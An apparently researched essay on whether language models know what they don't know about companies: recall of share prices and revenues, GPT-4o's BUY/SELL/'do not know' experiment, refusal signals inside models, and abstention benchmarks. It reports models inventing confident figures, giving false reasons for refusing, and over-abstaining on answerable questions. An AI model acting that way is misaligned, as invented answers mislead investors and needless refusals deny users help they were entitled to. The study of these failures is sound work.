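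GPT-4o reproduced some figures from memory almost exactly. It gave a closing value for the S&P 500 index for each of 8,488 trading days from 1990 to September 2023, with an average error of 0.61%. Its figures for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points.

Recall of individual share prices was much less consistent, even among the most famous companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found an average error of 0.37% for Meta and 1.8% for Google's parent company, but 27% for Microsoft and 36% for Apple. They suggest that longer price histories are harder to recall, since Apple and Microsoft were already listed in 1990 and Meta went public in 2012.

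Stock splits may also explain some of GPT-4o's apparent ignorance about Apple's share price. When a company splits its shares, data providers usually adjust the old prices to match the new, smaller shares. A model that learned the adjusted prices would look badly wrong when checked against the originals. Apple split its shares several times in this period and Meta never did, and nearly all of GPT-4o's errors for Apple were underestimates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did not test this explanation.

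Across the wider market, recall showed the same trends as in the revenue test. For each year, Lopez-Lira and colleagues drew 50 companies from each of five size groups and asked the model for their month-end prices. They counted an answer as withheld if the model returned "null" or zero.

| Period | Average error, smallest companies | Average error, largest companies | Withheld, smallest | Withheld, largest |
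|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to September 2023 | 25% | 11% | 36% | 19% |
| 2014 to September 2023 | 15% | 3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| After the cutoff, to December 2024 | 98% | 27% | 67% | 47% |

The middle row is the most relevant to whether models decline when they should. In those years, GPT-4o's errors were almost five times larger for the smallest companies than for the largest, yet it declined to answer about the smallest less than 2% of the time. When it did answer, it got the direction of the monthly price change right 80% of the time for the largest companies but only 49% of the time for the smallest. Its stated confidence had almost no correlation with the size of its errors, so it didn't help identify unreliable answers.

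The date had a far stronger effect on the model's answers. When asked about dates after its training cutoff, the model declined to answer two-thirds of the questions about the smallest companies. It gave a price for the remaining third, and those prices were off by 98% on average, although a few extreme misses could account for much of that. A question about today's share price, asked with web search switched off, is also a question about a date after the cutoff.

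When Lopez-Lira and colleagues included the prices from the previous two months in the prompt, the average error after the cutoff fell from 98% to 26% for the smallest companies and from 27% to 9% for the largest. This was a lot of help, since last month's price is usually a fair guess at this month's, but the error was still larger for the smallest companies.

GPT-4o also recognises text from large companies more often than text from small ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening remarks of 1,645 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, and asked the model to identify the company. It succeeded for 66% of calls by large companies, 41% by medium-sized ones and 31% by small ones. It recognised every call by Apple, even though it recalled Apple's share price poorly. A model that knows one kind of fact about a company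 therefore may not know another.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also point out that recall tests can only set a lower limit on what a model has memorized. A model that gives the right figure has stored it, but a failure may mean only that the prompt did not retrieve it. The two extra prices in the prompt cut the average error for Apple from 36% to 6%, and part of that improvement may come from memorized data that the question alone did not retrieve. The short question in the revenue test could also have missed some of what the models had stored.

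Other models recall prices too. *Profit Mirage* (2025) describes 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 averaged 85% on questions about prices and 93% on questions about how shares had reacted to events. The examples concern companies such as Apple, Nvidia and Tesla in fairly recent years, which models should recall best, so these scores are weak evidence of what models know about small firms.

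### Newer models, other countries and web search

The revenue test covers one fact about US-listed companies, and the models it used date from 2024 and early 2025. Those models had to answer from memory, whereas many chatbots can now search the web. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models, on companies listed outside the United States, or with web search, although several come close to one of these.

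There is little evidence on what 2026 models have memorized. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) tested gpt-6-luna's memory with undated snapshots of a month's prices, policy settings and headlines. The model gave the level of a well-known US index of consumer confidence to within 2.2 points on average, and to within one point in 67 of 147 months. But journalists report that index every month, and a small company's revenue gets no such coverage. Newer models may well have memorized more about small companies than GPT-4o had, but the index result doesn't show whether the gap between small and large companies has narrowed.

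Web search extends what a chatbot can tell an investor, because the model can look up a figure instead of remembering it. *LiveSearch* (2026) tested six current models on financial questions, which they answered using only search. One question asked for the latest closing price of Beijing Automotive, a company listed in Hong Kong. No model could have answered that reliably from memory, because the price changed from one trading day to the next. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest with 76.7%, which means that even the best model missed nearly a quarter of the questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.2% and GPT-6 Astra 74.5%.

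Those scores are not comparable with Llama-3-70B's 54% for 2017 because the questions differ. They are also not broken down by company size, the comparison that matters here. Search should narrow the gap for facts in official filings, but it may persist for anything that a small company's filings leave out.

Results for other countries are inconsistent. *FinFIRST* (2026) compared 15 search systems by market. On average, they passed 65% of questions about Hong Kong, 57% about the United States, 52% about mainland China and 45% about other markets. But in *FinDeepResearch* (2025), which tested longer company analyses in eight markets, Hong Kong was among the hardest. The best system there scored 36.4, compared with 42.5 for the United States and 46.7 for Singapore. Given this inconsistency, the differences between markets probably depend a lot on which questions each benchmark included.

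Where a model was developed may also affect how well it answers questions about companies in a given market. In *FinFIRST*, US models passed 67% of the questions about US companies, while Chinese models passed 54%. On Hong Kong questions, the two groups scored almost the same, at 64% and 65%. An investor who asks a Chinese model for advice on US shares may therefore face larger gaps than the US models' scores suggest, even with search.

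*FinFIRST* also counts a missing output as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. Its pass rates therefore measure how often a system found the requested information, but not whether it said so or made something up when it found nothing.

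## The experiment that offered buy, sell or "do not know"

Shah and colleagues followed their revenue test with a small experiment on stock recommendations. They asked GPT-4o about 2,751 US-listed companies and let it answer BUY, SELL or DNK ("do not know"). It chose DNK more often for small companies and BUY more often for large ones. That could mean GPT-4o abstains where its knowledge is poor, but Shah and colleagues did not compare these answers with how accurately it had recalled revenues.

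### Three requests in one conversation

The researchers first asked GPT-4o for a company's revenue in each year from 2018 to 2022, and told it to return only the revenue. They then asked it to predict the 2023 revenue from those figures. Finally, they told it to act as a financial expert and recommend BUY, SELL or DNK for 2024 "based on the information above". This sequence is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

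Shah and colleagues illustrate the steps with Apple. Their example lists revenues that grow from $265.6 billion in 2018 to $394.3 billion in 2022, forecasts $423.1 billion for 2023 and ends with BUY. The five past figures are correct, but Apple's revenue fell about 3% in 2023, to $383.3 billion, instead of rising 7% as forecast.

The prompt printed in the paper asks GPT-4o to supply the past revenues itself, although Shah and colleagues' slides describe this step as "show revenues for 2018-2023", which sounds as though they gave the model the true figures. If GPT-4o recalled false revenues for an obscure company, its forecast and recommendation were based on them, and nothing later in the conversation corrected them.

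The first two requests also didn't give the model a label for declining to answer. DNK appeared only in the third, and by then GPT-4o might already have invented five years of sales and a forecast. Those numbers could have made it less likely to answer DNK, but the experiment had no version without them for comparison.

Revenue alone, even if accurate, is a weak reason to buy a share. The prompt contained no share price, profits or debts, so a careful analyst might also have declined to recommend Apple. GPT-4o may therefore have answered DNK because the share's prospects were uncertain, or to avoid giving financial advice at all, and a one-word reply doesn't show which.

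The sample included only companies with revenue records for every year from 2018 to 2023. This excluded companies that collapsed during those years, including some that investors most needed to be warned about. The forecast and the recommendation both concerned the period after 30 September 2023, the date Shah and colleagues took as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, so the model's answers could not come from training data on how the shares had performed.

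### How to read the regression

Shah and colleagues report how each reply varied with the base-10 logarithm of market capitalisation:

| Reply | Constant | Slope (change for a company ten times larger) |
|---|---|---|
| DNK | 1.4804 | −0.0654 |
| BUY | −0.5766 | 0.0751 |
| SELL | 0.1006 | −0.0103 |

All three slopes are statistically significant at the 1% level. Their meaning is less clear. According to the paper, they come from the same regression as the revenue results, which was logistic, so each row should give log odds. For a company worth $100 million, the logarithm is 8, and the DNK row gives

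1.4804 − 0.0654 × 8 = 0.957

If 0.957 is log odds, the chance of DNK is 72%. The same calculation gives 51% for BUY and 50% for SELL. These add up to about 173%, which is impossible when each company receives only one label.

The numbers make sense as probabilities from a linear regression, which fits a straight line to outcomes coded as 1 or 0. If every reply has exactly one of three labels, the three lines must add up to 1 at every company size, so their constants must add up to 1 and their slopes to 0. The published constants add up to 1.0044 and the slopes to −0.0006. Logistic coefficients would not be expected to come this close. The small differences are larger than rounding would produce, but a few replies that matched none of the labels could explain them.

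This reading is an inference from the arithmetic, since Shah and colleagues do not report the share of each label by company size. If it is right, the lines give these shares:

| Company's value | DNK | BUY | SELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| $100 billion | 76% | 25% | −1% |

The SELL line gives an impossible share of −1% for the largest companies because a straight line can run past the possible range. The BUY line has the same problem for small companies, giving −0.6% for one worth $40 million. The table is therefore a rough guide, and it is least reliable for very small and very large companies.

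### From DNK to BUY

When a company is ten times larger, the share of "do not know" answers falls by 6.5 percentage points, the BUY share rises by 7.5 and the SELL share falls by 1. The few recommendations for companies worth $100 million split fairly evenly between BUY and SELL, but at $1 billion more than nine in ten are BUY.

In their slides, Shah and colleagues call these patterns "decision aversion for small caps" and a "large-cap bias toward BUY". They warn in the paper that such a bias could steer investment away from smaller companies. But "bias" implies that the large companies did not deserve their extra BUYs, and company size is the only characteristic in the regression. The same slopes would appear if GPT-4o recommended companies whose revenue it expected to grow, and it expected growth more often at large companies. The experiment also does not show whether those expectations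 were sound.

The percentage of DNK answers falls only gradually as companies get larger, from 96% for those worth $100 million to 76% for those worth $100 billion. Newspapers report the sales of $100 billion companies every quarter, so a lack of knowledge about them probably explains few of their DNKs. More likely, GPT-4o tended to avoid recommending any stock based on revenue, though somewhat less so for famous companies.

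The line also implies that GPT-4o made few recommendations. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) puts the median value of a US-listed company at about $560 million between 2021 and 2024. At that size, the line gives a DNK share of about 91%. If the typical company in the experiment was similar, GPT-4o gave a BUY or SELL for only about 250 of the 2,751.

A DNK share of 96% or more would strongly protect someone asking about a very small company if chatbots behaved the same way when nobody offered them DNK as an option.

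### Whether missing knowledge caused the abstentions

Shah and colleagues write that GPT-4o recommends small companies' shares less often because it lacks knowledge of their revenue. That is plausible, since it recalled small companies' revenues less well. But the regression relates the labels to company size, not to knowledge, and small companies differ in other ways. Their names are less familiar, their shares are riskier, and analysts publish fewer ratings of them for a model to learn from. Any of these differences could produce more DNKs even if GPT-4o knew every company's revenue equally well.

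Models with equal knowledge can abstain at very different rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models with questions built from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a reply that matched the subject's description 38.8% of the time. Llama gave a false reply 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%. The rest were abstentions, about 31% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Of the answers the models gave, 44% of Llama's and 60% of Gemma's were false. Judging the models' knowledge by how often they abstained would wrongly suggest that Llama knew much less.

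### The missing calibration test

Shah and colleagues could check whether GPT-4o's "do not know" answers matched the gaps in its knowledge. They have the companies' true revenues, and GPT-4o's figures are in its first reply in each conversation, so they would not need to question the model again. They could separate the companies whose revenues GPT-4o recalled correctly from those whose revenues it got wrong or left out, then count the "do not know" answers in each group.

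The counts would give two rates that *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines. The abstention rate is how often the model abstains on questions that call for abstention, and the over-abstention rate is how often it abstains on answerable questions. A useful "do not know" has a high abstention rate and a clearly lower over-abstention rate.

The overall share of DNKs is not a substitute for these two rates. Suppose GPT-4o recalled the revenues of 500 companies correctly and failed on another 500. In both invented rows below, the model answers DNK for 900 of the 1,000 companies.

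| | DNK, revenues right | DNK, revenues wrong or missing | Share of BUYs and SELLs on companies it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention tracks knowledge | 410 of 500 (82%) | 490 of 500 (98%) | 90% |
| Abstention unrelated to knowledge | 450 of 500 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) | 50% |

Only in the upper row is a BUY or SELL evidence that GPT-4o knows the company.

The comparison would have to be between companies of similar size. GPT-4o recalls large companies' revenues better and gives them fewer DNKs, so a table of all companies together could resemble the upper row even if the model had responded only to how well known each company was. If DNKs were still more common after wrong revenues among companies of about the same size, there would be a much stronger case that abstention depends on what the model knows.

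The experiment also did not test whether the recommendations were right. Testing that would require a start date, a holding period and a benchmark, none of which the prompt specifies. The benchmark matters because US share prices rose strongly in 2024, so a list made up almost entirely of BUYs on large companies would have made money even if the companies were chosen without skill.

A fuller test would also cover the companies for which GPT-4o chose DNK. Researchers could require a BUY or SELL for every company and check whether its picks did worse for the companies that had earlier received DNK. If they did no worse, the DNK answers had not screened out bad recommendations.

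*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a similar design, though not for stocks. The researchers first measured a model's confidence in its answers without letting it abstain. They then let it abstain, told it how confident it should be before answering, and tested whether its earlier confidence predicted its choice. When Qwen 80B had been 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of about 67%. If it had followed the instruction exactly, that threshold would have been 80%, so it abstained too readily. Applied to stocks, this design could show whether "do not know" reflects the model's doubts and whether those doubts are justified.

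### Other prompts and other models

People usually ask a chatbot "Should I buy this share?" without giving it a list of labels to choose from. The experiment did not test how GPT-4o answers when asked this way. It might explain that it lacks information, or it might recommend the share anyway.

Offering a model the option to abstain can itself cause it to abstain, as Moon found with the words "I abstain". *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on logic problems with and without the option "Unknown". On one set of answerable problems, GPT-5.4-nano got 61.9% right without the option and abstained on 69.4% with it. These figures add up to 131%, so at least 31% of the problems must be ones the model solved without the option but abstained on with it. On problems in more natural language, three leading models abstained less, on 15% to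 22%.

The size of the effect could differ for stocks, because logic problems supply everything needed for an answer and a question about an obscure company may not. But offering the label may account for part of the high DNK share, including the DNKs for very large companies. If so, an ordinary question that does not offer the label could draw many more recommendations.

Results for GPT-4o may also not hold for newer models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra, from the same company, abstained 63% of the time. The Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, and the Claude models between 36% and 48.5%.

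The researchers then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, which left abstention as the only good response. Every model abstained more often, but the increases were modest, and only two were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models differed far more in how readily they abstained in general than in how they reacted to a missing answer. A newer model could likewise answer "do not know" for almost every company or almost none, without knowing any more or less about them than other models.

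Shah and colleagues call the work a "tiny experiment" and note that it covers a single year. It also covers only one model and one wording of the prompt.

### An earlier prompt with YES, NO and UNKNOWN

Two years earlier, Lopez-Lira and Tang had given ChatGPT a similar choice about news. Their prompt told the model to pretend to be a financial expert and judge whether a headline was good or bad for a company's share price in the short term. The model was to answer YES for good news, NO for bad news and UNKNOWN if uncertain, then explain its answer in one sentence. The UNKNOWN option allowed for headlines that did not contain enough information.

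In the October 2025 version of the paper, they applied the prompt to 159,137 observations, each pairing a headline with a company and a date. The headlines covered 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, after the training data of their GPT-4 model ended. One headline was about the insurer Cigna dropping its pursuit of a rival, Humana. GPT-4 answered NO for Humana because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid. Reaching that answer required understanding takeovers more than remembering Humana's accounts.

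Unlike DNK, UNKNOWN expresses doubt about the effect of news that the model has just read. GPT-4 used it much less often than GPT-4o appears to have used DNK. In a random sample of 1,000 headlines, GPT-4 answered UNKNOWN to 36.6%. When Lopez-Lira and Tang asked the model to give its reasoning before its answer, the share rose only to 38.7%, and 93.5% of the answers stayed the same.

The researchers scored YES as 1, UNKNOWN as 0 and NO as −1. In their simulation, they bought the stock after a YES, sold it short (a bet that the price would fall) after a NO, and made no trade after an UNKNOWN. For news released outside trading hours, buying at the next market opening and selling at the close made money on 58% of days before trading costs. Because the strategy skipped UNKNOWN headlines, that figure does not show whether GPT-4 was right to answer UNKNOWN.

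The 58% applies to whole portfolios, which average out errors on individual companies, but an ordinary investor acts on one or two headlines. Discussing an early version of the study, Lopez-Lira told Fortune (2023) that ChatGPT was right about any single headline only 51% of the time, which made a YES about one company barely more useful than a coin toss.

Scoring UNKNOWN as 0 also treats it as a forecast that the news will have no effect. Share prices do not support that for small companies. Lopez-Lira and Tang calculated the average next-day return after each answer, defining small companies as those below the 20th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange.

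| GPT-4's answer | Small companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| YES | −0.04% | +0.12% |
| UNKNOWN | −0.48% | +0.07% |
| NO | −0.67% | −0.13% |

Among small companies, the average return after an UNKNOWN was much closer to the return after a NO than after a YES. Some of these headlines may have been bad news that the model failed to recognise. Fortune reported that in the early version of the paper, ChatGPT consistently answered "unknown" to headlines about chief executives or finance chiefs selling their own companies' shares, which the researchers regarded as bad news. In the 2025 version, GPT-4 answered YES or NO to more than 26,000 headlines about share dealings by company insiders. An investor who kept a small company's shares because they took UNKNOWN to mean the news was harmless would, on average, have lost money the next day.

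## How a model judges whether it knows a name

GPT-4o's answers don't reveal why it chose DNK, and outsiders cannot inspect the model's internal workings. Researchers have examined the internal workings of other models just before they decline a factual question. In several of these models, the reply depends heavily on whether the name in the question is familiar.

### Splitting a model's activity into signals

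A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and uses 2,048 numbers in each list. A number rarely means anything by itself, because the model spreads each idea over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites such a list as a mixture of a few patterns from a large dictionary. One built for the Qwen3-1.7B family describes each list with 50 of 32,768 patterns. Researchers then look at which texts bring out each pattern. If a pattern appears mainly in apologies, they treat it as a signal for apology. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many recognisable signals from a tiny one-layer model.

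If *x* is the model's list of numbers, the autoencoder approximates it as

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a pattern, each *a* is its strength (zero for nearly all patterns), and *b* is a constant. Researchers turn a signal up by adding an extra amount of its pattern, *αd*, while the model runs. If the reply changes, the signal can influence what the model does.

### Signals for known and unknown names

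In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, such as a player's birthplace and team, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

For each signal, the researchers subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. A signal active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown names would score 0.8. They then looked for signals that scored well on all four kinds of name, and found one for known names, which responds to "Michael Jordan", and another for unknown names, which responds to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

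Turning these signals up or down changed whether the model declined to answer. On 100 questions about unknown names, turning up the unknown-name signal made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time, and removing that signal made refusals much rarer. Turning up this signal also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. When the known-name signal was turned up instead, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

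The known-name signal was the weaker of the two. Strengthening it reduced refusals only slightly in the smaller Gemma model and not at all in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also had to strengthen it by about twice the normal size of the model's activity at that point.

One example shows that the reason a model gives for refusing can be misleading. The model knew nothing about a player called Leo Barnhorst, but when asked where he was born, it answered Berlin. When researchers turned up the unknown-name signal, it replied, "I do not have access to real-time information", even though its access to information had not changed.

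The signals also miss many unfamiliar names. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name signal was active for 53% of titles in the smaller Gemma model and 76% in Llama. Some titles may have resembled older ones, but this signal alone would often fail to identify a song as new to the model.

### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answers a question about a named person. The model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", a plausible guess about an unknown person, when it is only continuing a text. Its reply as a chat assistant is an apology that it can find no record of a sports figure with that name.

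A group of "can't answer" signals becomes active at the start of any chat question, so the model declines by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan's sport, his name activates "known answer" signals, which suppress the "can't answer" signals, and the model replies "Basketball".

When the researchers turned up the "known answer" signals in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. Turning them down in the question about Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. But turning up the "unknown name" signals was not enough to make it decline to answer the question about Jordan, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

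### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but does not know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" signals, and suppressing those signals strongly enough made the model decline to answer about him too.

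A model sometimes gets a fact wrong by drawing on something it associates with a name, as when it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. These errors are hard to detect from inside the model because they resemble real recall. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual sentences to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name and checked how much the model's output changed. A large change meant the answer had come from an association with the name.

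Errors caused by a familiar name made up 1% of answers about the least popular names and 14% of answers about the most popular. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline, using examples of errors that did not depend on the name. It then declined 82% of new cases of that kind, but only 28% of the cases where a familiar name had caused the error. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on the familiar-name errors increased the 28% rate only to 33%.

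Separate software that uses a model's internal activity to detect errors has the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues tested such detectors on Llama. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.91 to 0.93 on errors unrelated to the name and 0.58 to 0.69 on familiar-name errors. Internal activity may also add little to what can be detected from the reply alone. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), adding it to a detector that already used the model's output improved the score by 0.004 on open questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

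Larger models also make mistakes about names they recognise. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large collection of claims that GPT-4.1 had produced from memory and found that most of the false ones gave wrong details about real subjects. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of made-up names. Asking a chatbot "Do you know this company?" is therefore a poor way to check whether it has reliable information about the company.

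### Models that answer by default

Later work suggests that declining is the default only in some models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147, all about the period after its training data ended. It never declined any of the 153 questions on obscure older facts, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. It confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Academy Award for best actor, for example. Kazei found a signal for the opening words of a refusal but none for an invented answer. This model seems to invent an answer whenever it lacks a fact and nothing triggers a refusal.

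Llama 3.2 3B was about as accurate as Qwen overall, but of the questions about the later period that each model failed to answer correctly, Llama declined 97.5% and Qwen only about a third. Kazei attributes the difference to the training after pretraining. Meta taught its Llama 3 models to decline questions that they tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step.

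A model that starts a refusal may not finish it. When Kazei pushed Qwen's internal activity towards declining, 97% of the replies that had been wrong opened with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30% ended as refusals, and most of the others went on to give an answer. Such a reply would give an investor an answer with a caveat.

A model can register that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied 12 models from four families, using the names of real and invented Polish people and cities. In all four families, the models' internal activity differed between real and invented names. But when Brzezinka tested the largest model from each family for refusals, three never declined in 1,600 answers each. The fourth, Google's Gemma-4-12B, declined 44% of the time for real names and 62% for invented ones.

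Brzezinka could also change Gemma's behaviour by altering how familiar a name appeared to the model. Making well-known athletes appear unfamiliar raised refusals from 24% to 100%, and making unknown ones appear familiar lowered them from 73% to zero. Refusals also depended on the type of name, as Gemma declined more than half of the questions about people but only 3% of those about cities. Even with these refusals, its remaining answers were unreliable, and it was wrong on about 90% of the real names it did answer about.

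Bielik treats obscure names much like invented ones. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), it declined all five times for 28 of 42 obscure but real athletes, 24 of 42 invented ones and 7 of 42 famous ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes two groups of other models, one that often declines to discuss little-known people and one that always produces a confident biography.

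### A famous, a half-known and an unknown company

Ferrando and colleagues illustrated their signals with sentences about Walmart, FedEx and Honda, but did not test refusals about companies. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether recognising a company's name switches off a refusal, although *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses models' internal states to detect hallucinations in answers to financial questions. If models treat company names the way they treat athletes' names, a model that declines by default would stop declining when it recognises the company.

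| Company | Is the name familiar? | Does the model have the facts? | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Yes, so the refusal is off | Many of them | An answer, often right |
| Half-known | Enough to switch the refusal off | Few of them | An answer, often wrong |
| Unknown | No, so the refusal stays on | Almost none | "I do not know" |

Half-known companies are the most dangerous for an investor. Suppose a model's training text often lists the share price of a $2 billion manufacturer but seldom reports its sales. When someone asks for its 2019 revenue, the model recognises the name, which suppresses the refusal, and then produces a figure typical of manufacturers that size. If the person next asks whether to buy, the model may base its BUY on the invented figure. The reply looks just like one about a well-known company such as Apple. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names of this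 kind, so their results are little evidence of how the signals behave in the riskiest case.

The hypothesis fits the revenue tests, in which models gave more correct figures and more incorrect ones for larger companies. A familiar name would lead to more answers of both kinds. Training that rewards guessing could also produce this pattern, and both explanations could be true.

Unfamiliar names explain other GPT-4o results less well. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked it for share prices from 2014 to 2023, it withheld fewer than 2% of the prices for the smallest companies, even though the prices it gave had large errors. Perhaps even those companies' names were familiar enough, or perhaps GPT-4o answers price questions by default, as Qwen3-1.7B seems to do with older facts. GPT-4o withheld far more prices from after its cutoff, which also resembles Qwen's behaviour. Unfamiliar names also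 cannot explain most of its DNK answers for companies worth $100 billion.

Whether a model makes up an answer depends on the kind of question as well as the name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15 kinds of question about made-up subjects, including the chief executives of 200 companies and the headquarters of 200 companies. When asked who runs the non-existent Dalete Systems, one model answered "Golan Vekstein".

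Models invented answers more often for kinds of question where a simple formula could roughly convert the model's representation of a name into its representation of the answer. Across the 15 kinds, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 in the four main models. Lu and colleagues suggest that such regularities let a model produce a plausible answer without knowing the fact, though they did not test this explanation directly. If models invent answers more often when a plausible one is easy to produce, a request for BUY or SELL could be especially risky, because either word is a plausible reply about any company.

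### What a familiar name leaves out

Models that decline in this way do so based on how familiar a name is, which is only a rough guide to whether they know the facts a recommendation needs. A model may recognise a company and its products but have no record of its debts. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) makes a related distinction between identifying a real company and remembering how its shares performed. After the researchers removed names from the news, commercial models picked the right company from four candidates in 62% to 74% of cases, against 28% for guesses that ignored the text.

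A model can also become familiar with a company's name without learning much about the company. If promoters fill message boards with posts about a tiny company, a model trained on those posts may come to recognise the name while learning almost nothing about its finances. It could then start answering questions about a share that investors have particular reason to avoid.

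## Tests of whether models decline at the right moments

A model that declines mainly when a name looks unfamiliar will probably often answer questions it has no basis for answering. Benchmarks test this by asking questions that have no justified answer, or that many models cannot answer, and counting how often models answer anyway.

### Financial questions with a missing premise

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, started with 1,178 questions in the style of professional exams for financial analysts (in English) and accountants (in Chinese). They then removed a premise that the answer depended on, such as the valuation method, the accounting standard or the state of the economy. This produced 842 questions that look complete but have no single justified answer.

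One question asks what an auditor should do after finding a serious misstatement caused by fraud, but does not specify which auditing standards apply. GPT-5.1-mini chose two of the four listed measures in the English version, with a stated confidence of 85 out of 100, and all four in the Chinese version, with a stated confidence of 91.

Dai and colleagues tested 15 models: five general-purpose, five built for finance and five trained to reason at length. They first gave the models no option to decline and counted how often each model's answer matched the original exam's. GPT-5.1-mini scored 81% on the complete English questions and 89% on those with a premise missing. The two sets contain different mixes of questions, which may explain some of the difference. But a match on an incomplete question shows only that the model made the same assumption as the exam's writer, not that it noticed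 the missing premise.

The researchers then replaced the original correct option with "none of the above", so that choosing any specific answer was a mistake. The general-purpose models chose "none of the above" this often:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1-mini | 68% | 31% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 36% |

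On average, they failed to choose it for about a third of the English questions and three-fifths of the Chinese ones.

Even a correct choice here is weak evidence of abstention, because a model could silently assume the missing premise, work out the original answer, and pick "none of the above" when that answer isn't among the options. Dai and colleagues therefore checked whether eight models' explanations named the missing premise. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose "none of the above" for 89% of the English questions but named the missing premise for only 21%. In Chinese, the figures were 85% and 1%. Fin-R1-7B, a small finance model, was the best at explaining. It chose correctly for 84.5% of the English questions and named the premise for 42.5%.

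Some of these results may contain a reporting error. GPT-OSS-120B and two other reasoning models each have the same scores before and after the change of options, to two decimal places in both languages, which is unlikely to happen by chance for three models.

The question "Should I buy this share?" leaves out facts needed to answer it, such as how long the person will hold the share and how much they can afford to lose. If a model assumes these facts without saying so, its advice may not suit the person asking, however much information it has about the company.

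### An early test on company filings

Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions about US-listed companies in *FinanceBench*. In one configuration, where GPT-4-Turbo searched a shared store of company filings, it got 29 of 150 questions right and 20 wrong, and left 101 unanswered. Islam and colleagues considered a refusal better than a wrong answer.

By that standard, the system's refusals helped, but its remaining answers were still not safe to rely on. It answered 49 questions and got 41% of them wrong. With the earlier stakes of $10 and $15, those answers would have lost $10 in total, slightly worse than answering nothing. The filings contained the information needed, so many of the refusals probably occurred because the search failed to find it. Models and search tools have improved greatly since 2023.

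### Abstention after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* covers a much wider range of subjects, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion or on events after the model's training. Many lack a necessary detail, such as one that asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

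The 20 models, released in 2024 and early 2025, abstained almost every time on one set of unknowable questions and almost never on one set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average scores. More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining either, and on questions about recent events, which most resemble a question about a stock today, they tended to abstain less often when they should have.

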